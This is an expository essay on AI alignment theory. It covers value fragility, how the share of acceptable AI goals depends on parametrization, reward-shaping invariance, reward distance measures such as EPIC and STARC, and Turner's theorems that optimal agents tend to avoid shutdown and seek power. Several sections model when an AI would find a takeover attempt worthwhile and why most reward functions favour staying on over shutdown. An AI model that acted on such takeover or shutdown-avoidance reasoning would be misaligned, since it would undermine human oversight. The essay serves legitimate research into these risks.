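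Nate Soares used this distinction to answer the face comparison. Many face generators of the time were trained alongside a second network that judged whether an image was real. Soares argued that the relevant test was to search for the image that this second network scored as most face-like, and he expected the result not to look human. Other researchers had already found that optimizing an image to make a network's neurons respond as strongly as possible usually produces noise and strange patterns.

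A defender of Grace's comparison replied that nobody generates faces that way, and that she had claimed only that learned models don't leave out important features. Both points can be true. A system that imitates typical human choices stays mostly on options like those in its training data, so a concept that is accurate there may be good enough, but a system that searches for the highest score is more likely to leave that range.

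Researchers have also compared networks' measures of similarity with people's judgments, which is closer to what Wentworth asked for. In one experiment, 864 people judged how dissimilar pairs of faces looked, including pairs chosen because the networks' predictions differed. Networks trained to identify faces, classify objects or infer the scene behind an image matched people's judgments best. Networks trained on natural images typically did better than those trained on synthetic ones. So training can produce a distance measure close to the human one, at least for faces, but how close depends on the task and the data.

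The debate about values has partly shifted from whether an AI can understand them to whether it will care about them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data could fully specify. Language models now handle such categories far better than many people expected then. Many people who still worry about AI takeover say they always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it care about them. If they are right, a network can contain an accurate concept of "good" and still have an unacceptable goal.

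### How hard the agent pushes

Alex Turner reviewed Grace's post and its comments about a year later. He thought people were arguing about whether value is fragile without noticing that fragility is "a sensitivity measure" of how much the quality of the outcome changes when something disturbs the motives of whoever is shaping the future. The answer depends on the kind of disturbance and on the dynamics, meaning what happens between the motives and the outcome. Somebody who expects one AI to take over quickly and maximize a fixed utility function could reasonably call value fragile, while somebody who expects many AI systems under continuing human influence could deny it, even if both measured the distance between goals the same way.

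Wentworth preferred to keep the dynamics out of the definition. He argued that one could study which distances make value fragile, and then ask which distance matters in a particular scenario. If one AI takes over, the relevant distance might be the AI's own sense of similarity. In a world of competing companies, equally profitable outcomes might count as close. Wentworth and Turner settled on a formulation they both liked: replace the true utility function with a slightly different one, find the reachable world that scores highest under the new function, and see how that world scores under the original.

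The resource example follows this recipe, and we can change the dynamics without touching the goals. Turner mentions the *quantilizer*, an agent that does not pick its top option but chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of its options. Suppose an agent with the goal *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* behaves this way, with all splits equally available. For every *w* except 1/2, people get the following:

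| How the agent chooses | Average true value, as a share of the best |
|---|---|
| Its favourite split | 0% |
| At random from its best 1% of splits | 13% |
| At random from its best 10% | 41% |
| At random from its best half | 79% |

Suppose a goal *w* is acceptable if it leads to an average of at least 40% of the best value. Then essentially every *w* is acceptable for an agent that draws from the best tenth of its options, but essentially none is for a maximizer. Limiting the options also helps, since even the maximizer would leave people with 98% of the best value if a law guaranteed each good at least 40% of the resources.

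### Whether anyone can correct it

Grace's other objection in 2019 was that the usual argument assumes a sudden takeover, after which nobody can change the AI's values. If AI instead becomes a growing part of the world's systems, the outcome depends on how quickly people can correct its errors compared with how quickly its influence grows. She pointed out that many agents, including corporations and some individuals, already don't share broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep them roughly in line. She called this an empirical matter that had received little analysis.

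Suppose the maximizer of *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* starts from an even split and can shift only one percentage point of the resources each year. If people stop it after 20 years, the split is 70 to 30 and they still have 92% of the best value, so every *w* meets the 90% standard. After 40 years they have 60%, and after 50 years nothing. The early signs of trouble would be faint, because the value falls by only half a percent in the first five years. It falls more in the last ten years than in the first forty.

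Steve Byrnes, commenting on Grace's post, suggested that an AI could be easier to correct if it respected people's wish to stay in control. It would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could change course even if its other values were somewhat wrong. A goal that would be unacceptable in an unchecked maximizer might then be acceptable in such an AI.

Researchers still disagree about how far to assume that developers can correct their mistakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Yudkowsky and others still fear that AI will reach human-level generality before developers have had enough time for trial and error, but the expectation that developers must succeed on the first attempt has become less common. Transformer quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because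 progress is smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His argument supports counting more goals as acceptable only if people can detect the resulting errors and still have the power to fix them.

### How good is good enough

Besides their 50% standard for a "mostly-great" future, Moorhouse and MacAskill define a "eutopia" as a future with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future. They set the value of human extinction at zero, so a future is worth half as much as the best if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best and extinction.

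How close a future comes to the best value depends heavily on where the zero is set. One of their illustrative theories gives the best future a value of 1, extinction 0 and the worst future −1. It gives a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people only 0.0001, because value in this theory depends so heavily on scale. Moving the zero from extinction to the worst future raises the common-sense utopia from 0.01% of the best value to just over 50%, and raises extinction from 0 to exactly 50%.

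Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral theories are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a wonderful civilization that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Theories that put an upper limit on value can still be fussy. If they limit the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately, a tiny proportion of bad can remove much of a vast civilization's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill see serious problems with the easygoing theories that remain. For example, under some of them, a minute change in the balance of good and bad can turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia.

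They also suggest that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one ruins the whole. In their toy model there are five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile, which serves as the best feasible one, reaches about 0.48. We can calculate how many futures meet each standard, and compare this with a model that takes the average of the five factors:

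| How the factors combine | At least 50% of the best feasible value | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.6% | 0.18% |
| Average | 69% | 1.3% |

In both models, a smaller share of futures qualifies as the standard rises, though the way the factors combine matters more at 50% than at 90%. These shares come from an invented distribution of futures, so they do not measure the share of goals that is acceptable. They do show that futures at least 90% as good as the best can be rare even when nothing is trying to make the future bad.

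A standard can also be so strict that most people's goals fail it. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends endorse values that Yudkowsky treats as ruinous, such as being content to repeat the best experience forever. He argues that if extreme optimization makes every small difference disastrous, then most humans may be as bad as paperclip maximizers by each other's standards, unless their values converge on reflection. AI Impacts is more hopeful, arguing that if human values form a region instead of a point, a future run by an AI whose values fall inside that region need not be worse, in expectation, than one run by some other human.

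Suppose people in the resource example maximize *a*<sup>*w*</sup>*b*<sup>1−*w*</sup> themselves, with *w* ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. A person at one end of this range would get only 71% of the best achievable value from the split preferred by a person at the other end. Each would reject the other's goal at a 90% standard and accept it at 50%.

### Losing value and losing control

An AI that would waste the future if it took over would not necessarily try to take over. Carlsmith makes this distinction in another 2024 essay, on the role of value fragility in the case for AI risk. If takeover is easy enough, an AI might attempt it for a small gain, even if a world run by people would already give it 99% of the value it could hope for. An AI with exactly the right values might also take over and rule benevolently. Neither AI's reason for taking over depends on value fragility.

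The fragility of values matters more to an AI's choice when takeover is risky, because the AI then has to compare the gamble with what it can expect if people remain in charge. If values are fragile, the AI may find a future run by people as worthless as people would find a future run by the AI.

Suppose people in charge choose the even split, and an AI scores the outcome as zero if it attempts a takeover and fails. The attempt raises the AI's expected score only if the chance of success exceeds the AI's score for the even split divided by its score for its favourite split.

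| The AI's goal | What people get if it takes over | Chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| *a*<sup>0.7</sup>*b*<sup>0.3</sup> | 92% of the best value | above 92% |
| 0.51*a* + 0.49*b* | nothing | above 98% |
| 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* | nothing | above 56% |

The AI in the middle row would be a disastrous ruler, but it has the least to gain from ruling. For goals of the form *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*, the share of *w* for which a takeover attempt is not worthwhile is 1/*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of success and is at least one half. By the standard "does not attempt a takeover", the share of these goals that is acceptable is 67% when the chance of success is 60%, 11% when it is 90%, and zero when success is certain. By the standard "would give people 90% of the best value after a takeover", the share is zero whatever the chance of success.

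Carlsmith adds that values are less fragile if an agent gives some weight to how things go by other people's standards. We can add *k*√(*ab*) to the goal *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*, where *k* is how much the AI cares about what people value. The AI then leaves people with *k*/√(*k*<sup>2</sup> + (2*w* − 1)<sup>2</sup>) of the best value. With *k* = 1, an AI that otherwise cares only about the first good still gives people 71%, and 48% of all *w* meet the 90% standard. With *k* = 0.1, that AI gives people about 10%, and only 5% of *w* meet the standard. Some concern for people prevents the total loss, but it has to be fairly strong to meet a demanding standard.

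### Too fond of green tea

If a goal only has to avoid catastrophe to count as acceptable, many imperfect goals can qualify. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines an AI that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea. Its goal is not quite what people want, so it is misaligned, but nothing terrible follows. He argues that misalignment has to be much worse than this to support a forecast of disaster. The AI might care far too little about whether humanity loses control, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss, which he calls "rapid swamping".

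Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large. Well-known examples of AIs that learn the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys when it should have opened chests. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model can identify the moral objection, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do.

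Whether a slight preference for green tea outweighs an AI's other goals depends on how many points it can add in total. Suppose an AI's scoring subtracts 1,000 points if humans lose control of their future and adds 0.001 points for every planet whose inhabitants drink green tea all day, and the AI can create such planets only by taking control from humans. Taking control would lower its score by almost 1,000 points if it could reach only one planet, but would raise its score if it could reach more than a million, unless additional planets stopped adding points before then.

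## Choosing coordinates for goals

People can agree on which goals are acceptable but disagree about their share of all goals, because that share depends on how each person labels goals with numbers. This labelling, called a *parametrization*, gives any collection of goals a length, area or volume. A density that is uniform under one parametrization is usually not uniform under another, as in Bertrand's chord problem.

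The choice of coordinates can greatly affect the share of goals that count as acceptable. For example, suppose an agent gives human welfare a weight *w* and paperclips the remaining 1 − *w*, and its goal is acceptable when *w* exceeds 0.9.

### How a density changes with the label

Suppose *x* is a label with density *p<sub>X</sub>*, and *y* is a new label that changes smoothly with *x* and always in the same direction. The density of the new label is

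*p<sub>Y</sub>*(*y*) = *p<sub>X</sub>*(*x*) |*dx*/*dy*|

where *x* and *y* label the same goal. Changing the label moves no probability from one goal to another. If the new scale spreads a group of goals over twice the length, the group keeps its probability, so the curve above it must be half as high. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) illustrates this with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then doubled. The result lies between 0 and 2, with a density of 1/2 throughout. When each goal has several labels, the absolute value of a determinant, the Jacobian, replaces |*dx*/*dy*| and does the same job for small volumes.

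We can relabel the agent's goals by the ratio *r* = *w*/(1 − *w*). A goal is acceptable when *r* exceeds 9. If *w* has a flat density, *r* has density 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and the area under this curve above 9 is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, just as before. Relabeling changes the share only if somebody assumes a flat density over the new label instead of converting the old density.

### Five labels for one weight

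The table shows what happens if we do assume a flat density each time. In the last three rows, we limit the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) to between 1/1,000 and 1,000, because a flat density cannot cover an infinite range.

| Label with a flat density | Acceptable when | Acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | *w* is above 0.9 | 10% |
| Angle whose tangent is *w*/(1 − *w*) | the angle is above 83.7° | 7% |
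| Logarithm of *w*/(1 − *w*) | the ratio is above 9 | 34% |
| Ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) | the ratio is above 9 | 99.1% |
| Reversed ratio (1 − *w*)/*w* | the reversed ratio is below 1/9 | 0.011% |

For the logarithm, the acceptable stretch has length ln(1,000/9) = 4.71 out of a total of ln(1,000,000) = 13.82. For the angle, the acceptable stretch is the last 6.3° of 90°.

There is a reason to use each label. The weight *w* is natural if we think of the agent as dividing a budget. The angle is natural if we draw the two concerns as axes and the goal as an arrow, since doubling both weights lengthens the arrow without changing its angle or what the agent prefers. The logarithm suits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the ratio. The ratio and its reverse are exchange rates that differ only in direction, like dollars per euro and euros per dollar.

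Converting the densities back to *w* shows what each choice implies about agents. If the logarithm is flat, *w* has a density proportional to 1/(*w*(1 − *w*)), which is lowest in the middle and rises steeply at both ends. Only 32% of agents then have a *w* between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 80% when *w* itself is flat and 86% when the angle is. Choosing the logarithm therefore means assuming that most agents care overwhelmingly about one thing, which might be true but needs evidence.

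The share of acceptable goals also depends on the range of the ratio. With a uniform distribution over the logarithm of the ratio, the share is 2.3% if the ratio runs from 1/10 to 10 and 42% if it runs from one millionth to a million. The share approaches 50% as the range grows.

Naming a physical procedure helps, but it may still leave a parameter to choose, such as a standard deviation. Neural networks often compute a share *w* from a number *x* that can take any value, using the formula *w* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which makes *x* the logarithm of the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*). Suppose *x* follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The acceptable share is then 1.4% if the standard deviation is 1, 23% if it is 3, and 41% if it is 10.

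### Any share between 0 and 100%

The acceptable share varies across many labels besides these five. Suppose we label each goal by *u* = *w<sup>k</sup>*, where *k* is any positive number. The new label rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *w* does, so it distinguishes the same goals. A goal is acceptable when *u* exceeds 0.9*<sup>k</sup>*, so if *u* has a flat density, the acceptable share is 1 − 0.9*<sup>k</sup>*.

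Setting *k* = 1 gives the original 10%, *k* = 6.58 gives 50%, *k* = 43.7 gives 99%, and *k* = 0.095 gives 1%. For any target share *s* strictly between 0 and 1, the exponent is *k* = ln(1 − *s*)/ln 0.9. No positive *k* gives a share of exactly 0% or 100%, because the label of *w* = 0.9 always falls strictly between 0 and 1.

The same freedom exists when a goal has many labels. *Normalizing Flows* (Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker, 2019) reviews a machine learning method that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, through a chain of reversible maps until it matches a complicated one, such as that of natural images. The paper cites proofs that, under reasonable assumptions, such a map can turn any distribution into any other.

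Conversely, any prior over *w* with a positive density becomes uniform if each value is relabeled with the probability that the prior gives to everything below it. Someone who thinks that 1% of goals are acceptable and someone who thinks that 99% are can therefore both describe their prior as uniform. Calling a prior uniform rules out almost nothing unless they also name the coordinates or find a symmetry requirement that singles some out.

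Candidate labels that are mild distortions of each other give similar odds that a goal is acceptable. If a relabelling stretches no part of the range more than *r* times as much as any other part, it changes those odds by at most a factor of *r*. The angle stretches the middle of the range of *w* twice as much as the ends, so it can at most halve or double the odds. The actual odds are 1 to 9 when the weight is uniformly distributed and about 1 to 13 when the angle is. The logarithm stretches the ends of its range about 250 times as much as the middle, so it could change the odds by a factor of up to about 250.

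### Labels that describe the same goal

Different labels can represent the same goal, and we can remove these differences before measuring anything. A *positive affine transformation* multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds the same constant to each. Two utility functions express the same preferences over all gambles exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other.

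We can standardize a utility function by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. For example, the utilities 10, 3 and 0 become 1, 0.3 and 0, and so do the equivalent utilities 21, 7 and 1. With three outcomes and no ties, a goal then consists of a ranking and one number between 0 and 1, the utility of the middle outcome.

Reward functions have many more duplicates, mainly because of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. To see why the form of this bonus matters, suppose a robot can walk between a hallway and a stairwell, and can reach a charger from the stairwell. Reaching the charger earns 10 points and ends the task. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going from the hallway to the stairwell and then directly to the charger is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points.

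To steer the robot in the right direction, a designer might add 4.5 points for every step into the stairwell. The robot then does best by walking in and out of the stairwell forever, which earns about 23.7 points, compared with 13.5 for going to the charger. Potential shaping with Φ = 5 in the stairwell and Φ = 0 elsewhere gives the same 4.5 points on the way in but subtracts 5 on the way out. A round trip now adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, and going straight to the charger is again worth 9.

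In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping of this form never changes an agent's best policy, or rule for choosing actions. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Any other change might alter it, unless we assume more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward design to bonuses that, like the designer's, lacked this form.

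Any region of reward space that has volume, however small, contains duplicates. If we add a small enough shaping term to a reward function inside the region, the result is still inside it. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof. Measuring volume in the raw space of rewards therefore counts each goal many times.

Someone asking what a perfect optimizer would do can treat these duplicates as one goal, but someone asking what training will produce may need to keep them apart. The theorem is about which policy is best, and a system in training may not find that policy. People usually shape a reward to speed up learning, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that shaped and unshaped rewards are interchangeable for every learning rule, or for systems that estimate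 values with neural networks.

### Measuring how far apart two goals are

Comparing raw utilities is also a poor way to judge whether two goals are similar. Utilities of 0.01, 0.003 and 0 are very close to their negatives, even though the negatives express the opposite preferences. They are much further from 10, 3 and 0, which express the same preferences. Researchers who train AI systems to learn rewards from people need a better comparison to tell how close the learned reward is to the real one.

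Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by replacing each reward function *R* with a standard version:

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

Here *a* is the action that takes the agent from *s* to *s*′, and E is an average over randomly chosen situations *S* and *S*′ and actions *A*. If shaping raises the reward for entering a situation, it lowers the average reward for leaving it, and the two effects cancel in this formula. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the standard versions of the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions (steps from one situation to another). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for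 opposites.

In one test, Gleave and colleagues compared rewards on a grid of nine squares. Two that looked quite different were rescaled and shaped versions of each other, so their distance was 0. Another two had a distance of 0.27, although they led to the same best policy when the agent always moved as intended. Their best policies differed if the agent sometimes slipped, because one of the rewards included a cliff that was worth a detour to avoid.

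The answer still depends on the choice of transitions. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which an agent has to go around a wall. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except at one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.017 with transitions from an agent that moved at random, 0.00005 with transitions from an expert, and 0.397 with a mixture. For the four rewards they learned from data, the choice of transitions changed the distance by less than a factor of two. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions.

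Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the values may be inaccurate. Their own distance accounts for how the environment works. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, described a family of distances. Each one removes shaping and any differences in how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes that leave the average unchanged. It then divides each reward by some measure of its size and computes the distance between the two that remain.

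Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose, as measured by one reward, when it is guided by the other. Any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors. EPIC lacks these properties, and can even assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. For example, suppose an agent earns points only by pulling a lever, with 1 point if a red light follows and 0.5 if a green one does. Swapping the two numbers does not change the agent's goal, which is to pull the lever as often and as early as it can.

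Later work has dealt with practical limits. For example, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) is about comparing rewards when data is available for only a few of the possible transitions.

EPIC and STARC also differ on whether the equivalence of two goals depends on the environment. STARC compares rewards in one environment, while EPIC includes transitions that are impossible in training, because they may become possible later. Goals that match in one environment can diverge in another, as they did for the two agents with the unreliable machine. A forecast about an AI that could greatly change its environment should therefore not merge goals that are equivalent only in the current one.

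### What remains to be chosen

Removing duplicates identifies which labels describe the same goal, but it does not determine how much probability each goal gets. Suppose an agent's utilities for three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and consider the chance that the middle utility lies in the top tenth of the range between the lowest and the highest. An agent with such utilities is cautious, in that it would rather have the middle outcome for certain than a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst.

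| Distribution of each utility | Chance of each ranking | Chance that the middle outcome is in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/6 | 10% |
| Normal | 1/6 | 8.7% |
| Exponential | 1/6 | 5.3% |
| Exponential, reversed | 1/6 | 18.2% |

With uniform draws, the middle utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so there is a 10% chance that the agent is cautious, meaning that the gap below the middle utility is more than nine times as large as the gap above it. An exponential density is highest at zero and falls steadily, so most outcomes get a low utility and a few get a high one. The gap below the middle utility is then half as large, on average, as the gap above it, and the chance of caution drops to 1/(1 + 2 × 9) = 1/19. Reversing the exponential produces agents that find most outcomes tolerable and a few terrible, and they are cautious more than three times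 as often as agents with exponential utilities.

For normal draws, standardizing turns each goal into a direction on a circle, with all directions equally likely. Each ranking takes up 60° of the circle, and the cautious goals take up 5.2° of each 60°, or 8.7%. Drawing the three utilities uniformly from a ball also gives 8.7%, but drawing them uniformly from a cube gives 10%. So even with fixed coordinates, "uniform" can refer to at least two distributions that give different shares.

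All four distributions give each ranking the same chance, because none of them treats one outcome differently from another. A claim that depends only on how an agent ranks outcomes therefore gives the same result under all four, but the result for a claim about the agent's attitude to gambles depends on which distribution is used.

Even the share of goals that rank a given outcome first can change if the standardization treats outcomes differently. To explain the geometry of their distances, Skalse and colleagues describe fixing one outcome's utility at 0 and scaling the others so that their squares add up to 1. With three outcomes, this again turns every goal into a point on a circle. They do not suggest drawing goals at random from this circle, but someone who wanted a fraction could easily do so. If we fix extinction at 0 and make all points on the circle equally likely, flourishing is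 the agent's favourite outcome 37.5% of the time. If we instead fix flourishing at 0, which leaves the set of possible preferences unchanged, it is the favourite only 25% of the time.

How size is measured also has practical effects. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing rewards on 49,152 pairs in randomly generated environments, and checked how well each predicted the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. When they measured size by the square root of the sum of squares, EPIC's distance correlated with this loss at 0.778 and a STARC distance at 0.856. When they instead measured both size and distance in EPIC using versions of the largest single entry, its correlation fell to 0.052.

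### The number of dimensions

Small differences between coordinates matter more when it takes many numbers to specify a goal. The environments in that experiment had 32 situations and 4 actions, so a reward function had 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. By Skalse and colleagues' count, removing the duplicates leaves 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions, and ignoring overall size leaves a 95-dimensional surface. Halving the radius of a small region on that surface divides its volume by 2<sup>95</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Two distance measures that agree to within a factor of two can therefore give vastly different shares of goals that count as close to the right one.

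If all directions in those 96 dimensions are equally likely, the chance that a random goal has a correlation above 0.9 with a given goal is less than one in 10<sup>35</sup>. With only two dimensions, it would be 14%. A correlation below –0.9 is just as rare, and the typical random goal is almost uncorrelated with the given one. A low correlation alone does not make a goal catastrophic, because the results also depend on the agent's options and on how strongly it optimizes.

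A simpler version of the argument from dimension lists the things an AI has to get right. Suppose there are a hundred requirements, and a goal has a 0.9 chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.003%. Now suppose the requirements depend on only five independent factors, with twenty requirements for each factor. A goal that gets a factor right meets all twenty of its requirements, and a goal that gets it wrong meets none of them. If the chance of getting each factor right is 0.9, the chance of meeting any single requirement is still 0.9, but the chance of meeting all hundred is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%.

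The 0.9 figure alone barely constrains the share of acceptable goals. If every goal failed exactly ten of the hundred requirements, with each requirement equally likely to be among the ten, no goal would be acceptable. If each goal met either all the requirements or none, 90% would be acceptable. Now suppose half of all goals come from systems that understand what people want, and these goals meet each requirement with probability 0.999, while the other half meet each with probability 0.801. The average is still 0.9, and about 45% of goals meet all hundred.

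The acceptable share also depends heavily on the chance of meeting each requirement. With a hundred independent requirements, the share is 0.003% if each chance is 0.9, 0.6% if each is 0.95, and 37% if each is 0.99. As with *w*, the chance of meeting one requirement depends on the coordinates used for it.

The number of independent requirements depends on how someone represents goals. A person who lists "health" as one requirement with a 90% chance of being met might later split it into physical and mental health. If the two parts are independent and each is given a 90% chance, the chance of meeting both falls to 81%, although the goals have not changed. To keep the original 90%, each part would need a chance of about 95% if they are independent, or 90% if they always go together. Someone who argues from a long list of requirements therefore has to show that an AI could fail each one separately,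 because the length of the list depends on how finely its author divided it.

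## Choosing the list of outcomes that goals rank

In the example of the cautious agent, all four distributions of utilities gave every ranking of the outcomes the same chance because they have *permutation symmetry*, meaning that they stay the same if we swap utilities between outcomes. Under any prior with this symmetry, the chance that an agent ranks a particular outcome first depends only on how many outcomes are on the list, not on the shape of the distribution.

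So if *k* of *N* outcomes are acceptable and a capable agent gets whichever outcome it ranks first, the acceptable share of goals is *k*/*N*, as it was when we gave all rankings equal weight. If one of ten outcomes is acceptable, the share is 10%.

### Splitting outcomes

We can turn the same ten outcomes into a longer list by describing some of them in more detail. We might split the acceptable outcome into 91 variants by which language people speak or what music they play, or split each bad outcome into 100 variants by what covers the planet after everyone has died.

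| List of outcomes | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share of rankings with an acceptable outcome first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Acceptable outcome split into 91 | 91 | 9 | 91% |
| Each unacceptable outcome split into 100 | 1 | 900 | 0.11% |
| Every outcome split into 100 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

In general, splitting each acceptable outcome into *a* variants and each unacceptable one into *b* multiplies the odds of an acceptable goal by *a*/*b*. Splitting all outcomes equally finely leaves the odds unchanged, but there is no obvious way to tell whether a list does so. For example, a list could distinguish futures in which people flourish by the songs they write, and futures in which people are extinct by how the rubble is arranged.

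The extra variants also make no difference if they must share a utility. An agent that cares whether people survive, but not about the rubble, gives all 100 variants of each bad outcome the same utility. That leaves ten groups to rank, and the acceptable share returns to 10%.

A prior that makes variants in the same group share a utility is symmetric over the ten groups but not over the 901 outcomes, because swapping utilities between variants from different groups would leave variants in the same group with different utilities. Anyone who appeals to symmetry therefore has to say which list the prior is symmetric over, just as anyone who appeals to indifference has to say which quantity it applies to.

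### What "most goals" means in the power-seeking theorems

The best-developed theorems about "most goals" began with *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They are about how many goals would lead a perfect optimizer to avoid shutdown or keep its options open, not how many goals are acceptable. The first number affects the second if an AI that nobody can switch off is unacceptable.

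In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its goal is a reward function that gives each state a number. Their main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and it can never go back. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two further states. The agent can stay in either of these two states on the right, but in only one of them on the left, though there it can also alternate between the two.

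Suppose the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless run. Rewards it collects only once don't affect this average, so only where it ends up matters.

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its *permuted copies*, which assign the same numbers to different states. They say that most reward functions favour staying on over shutting down if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permuted copies favour staying on as favour shutting down.

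The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a resting state on the right makes that resting state better than shutdown, so the agent stays on. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, because swapping again restores the originals. Each copy that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so copies that favour shutdown can never be in the majority.

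Suppose, for example, that one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. This reward function has eight copies, one for each place to put the 1. One copy favours shutdown. Four favour staying on, because the agent can spend at least half its time in any of the four states inside the rooms. In the other three, the 1 is at the start or an entrance, so the agent's long-run average reward is zero whatever it does.

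Because the argument works for each reward function and its copies separately, staying on is at least as likely as shutting down under any prior with permutation symmetry, but it can be less likely under other priors. Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent can get after leaving it, averaged over a prior over reward functions. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then for a very patient agent, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a resting state on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. But if every reward function in the prior rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the most power.

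The result extends to much larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a "game over" state, while one who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions over these states, a player who maximizes average reward avoids the ghost, although most of these functions don't resemble the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that discount future rewards, but it requires a stricter similarity between the options. In the earlier example, going right beats going left for most reward functions, however much the agent discounts future rewards, because the room on the right contains a relabelled copy of the one on the left and has an extra place to rest.

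Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "most" gives every permuted copy equal weight, and that people may be more likely to specify some copies than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find copies that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### From a half to three quarters

A definition that requires only "at least as many" guarantees only that at least half of the copies, leaving out ties, favour staying on. Turner and colleagues wondered whether the guarantee would be stronger if many different swaps worked, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that it is in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If *n* suitable swaps turn each copy that favours shutdown into *n* distinct copies that favour staying on, then at least *n* times as many copies favour staying on as favour shutdown.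 In the example with two rooms, shutdown can trade rewards with three resting states, so at least three quarters of the copies favour staying on.

They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has only three final outcomes: the ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and eating one of the fruits has the highest in the other four. This is the *k*/*N* rule again, since the player survives in two of the three outcomes.

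Turner and Tadepalli also show that the agent does not need to be optimal. A player who always picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility avoids the ghost in four of the six cases too. The tendency to avoid the ghost depends on whether changing the utilities can redirect the agent from the ghost to the fruit, so an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its utilities are does not have it.

One reader of Turner's work pointed out a similar effect in an old chess experiment, in which a program scored positions with random numbers and played against itself. The version that looked further ahead consistently won. A move that leaves more possible continuations gives the program more random numbers to choose from, so it is more likely to lead to an extreme one. The program therefore tended to choose moves that gave its pieces more freedom, which is also an advantage in real chess.

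### Splitting shutdown

The guarantee of three quarters depends on a list in which shutdown is a single state. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states but can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

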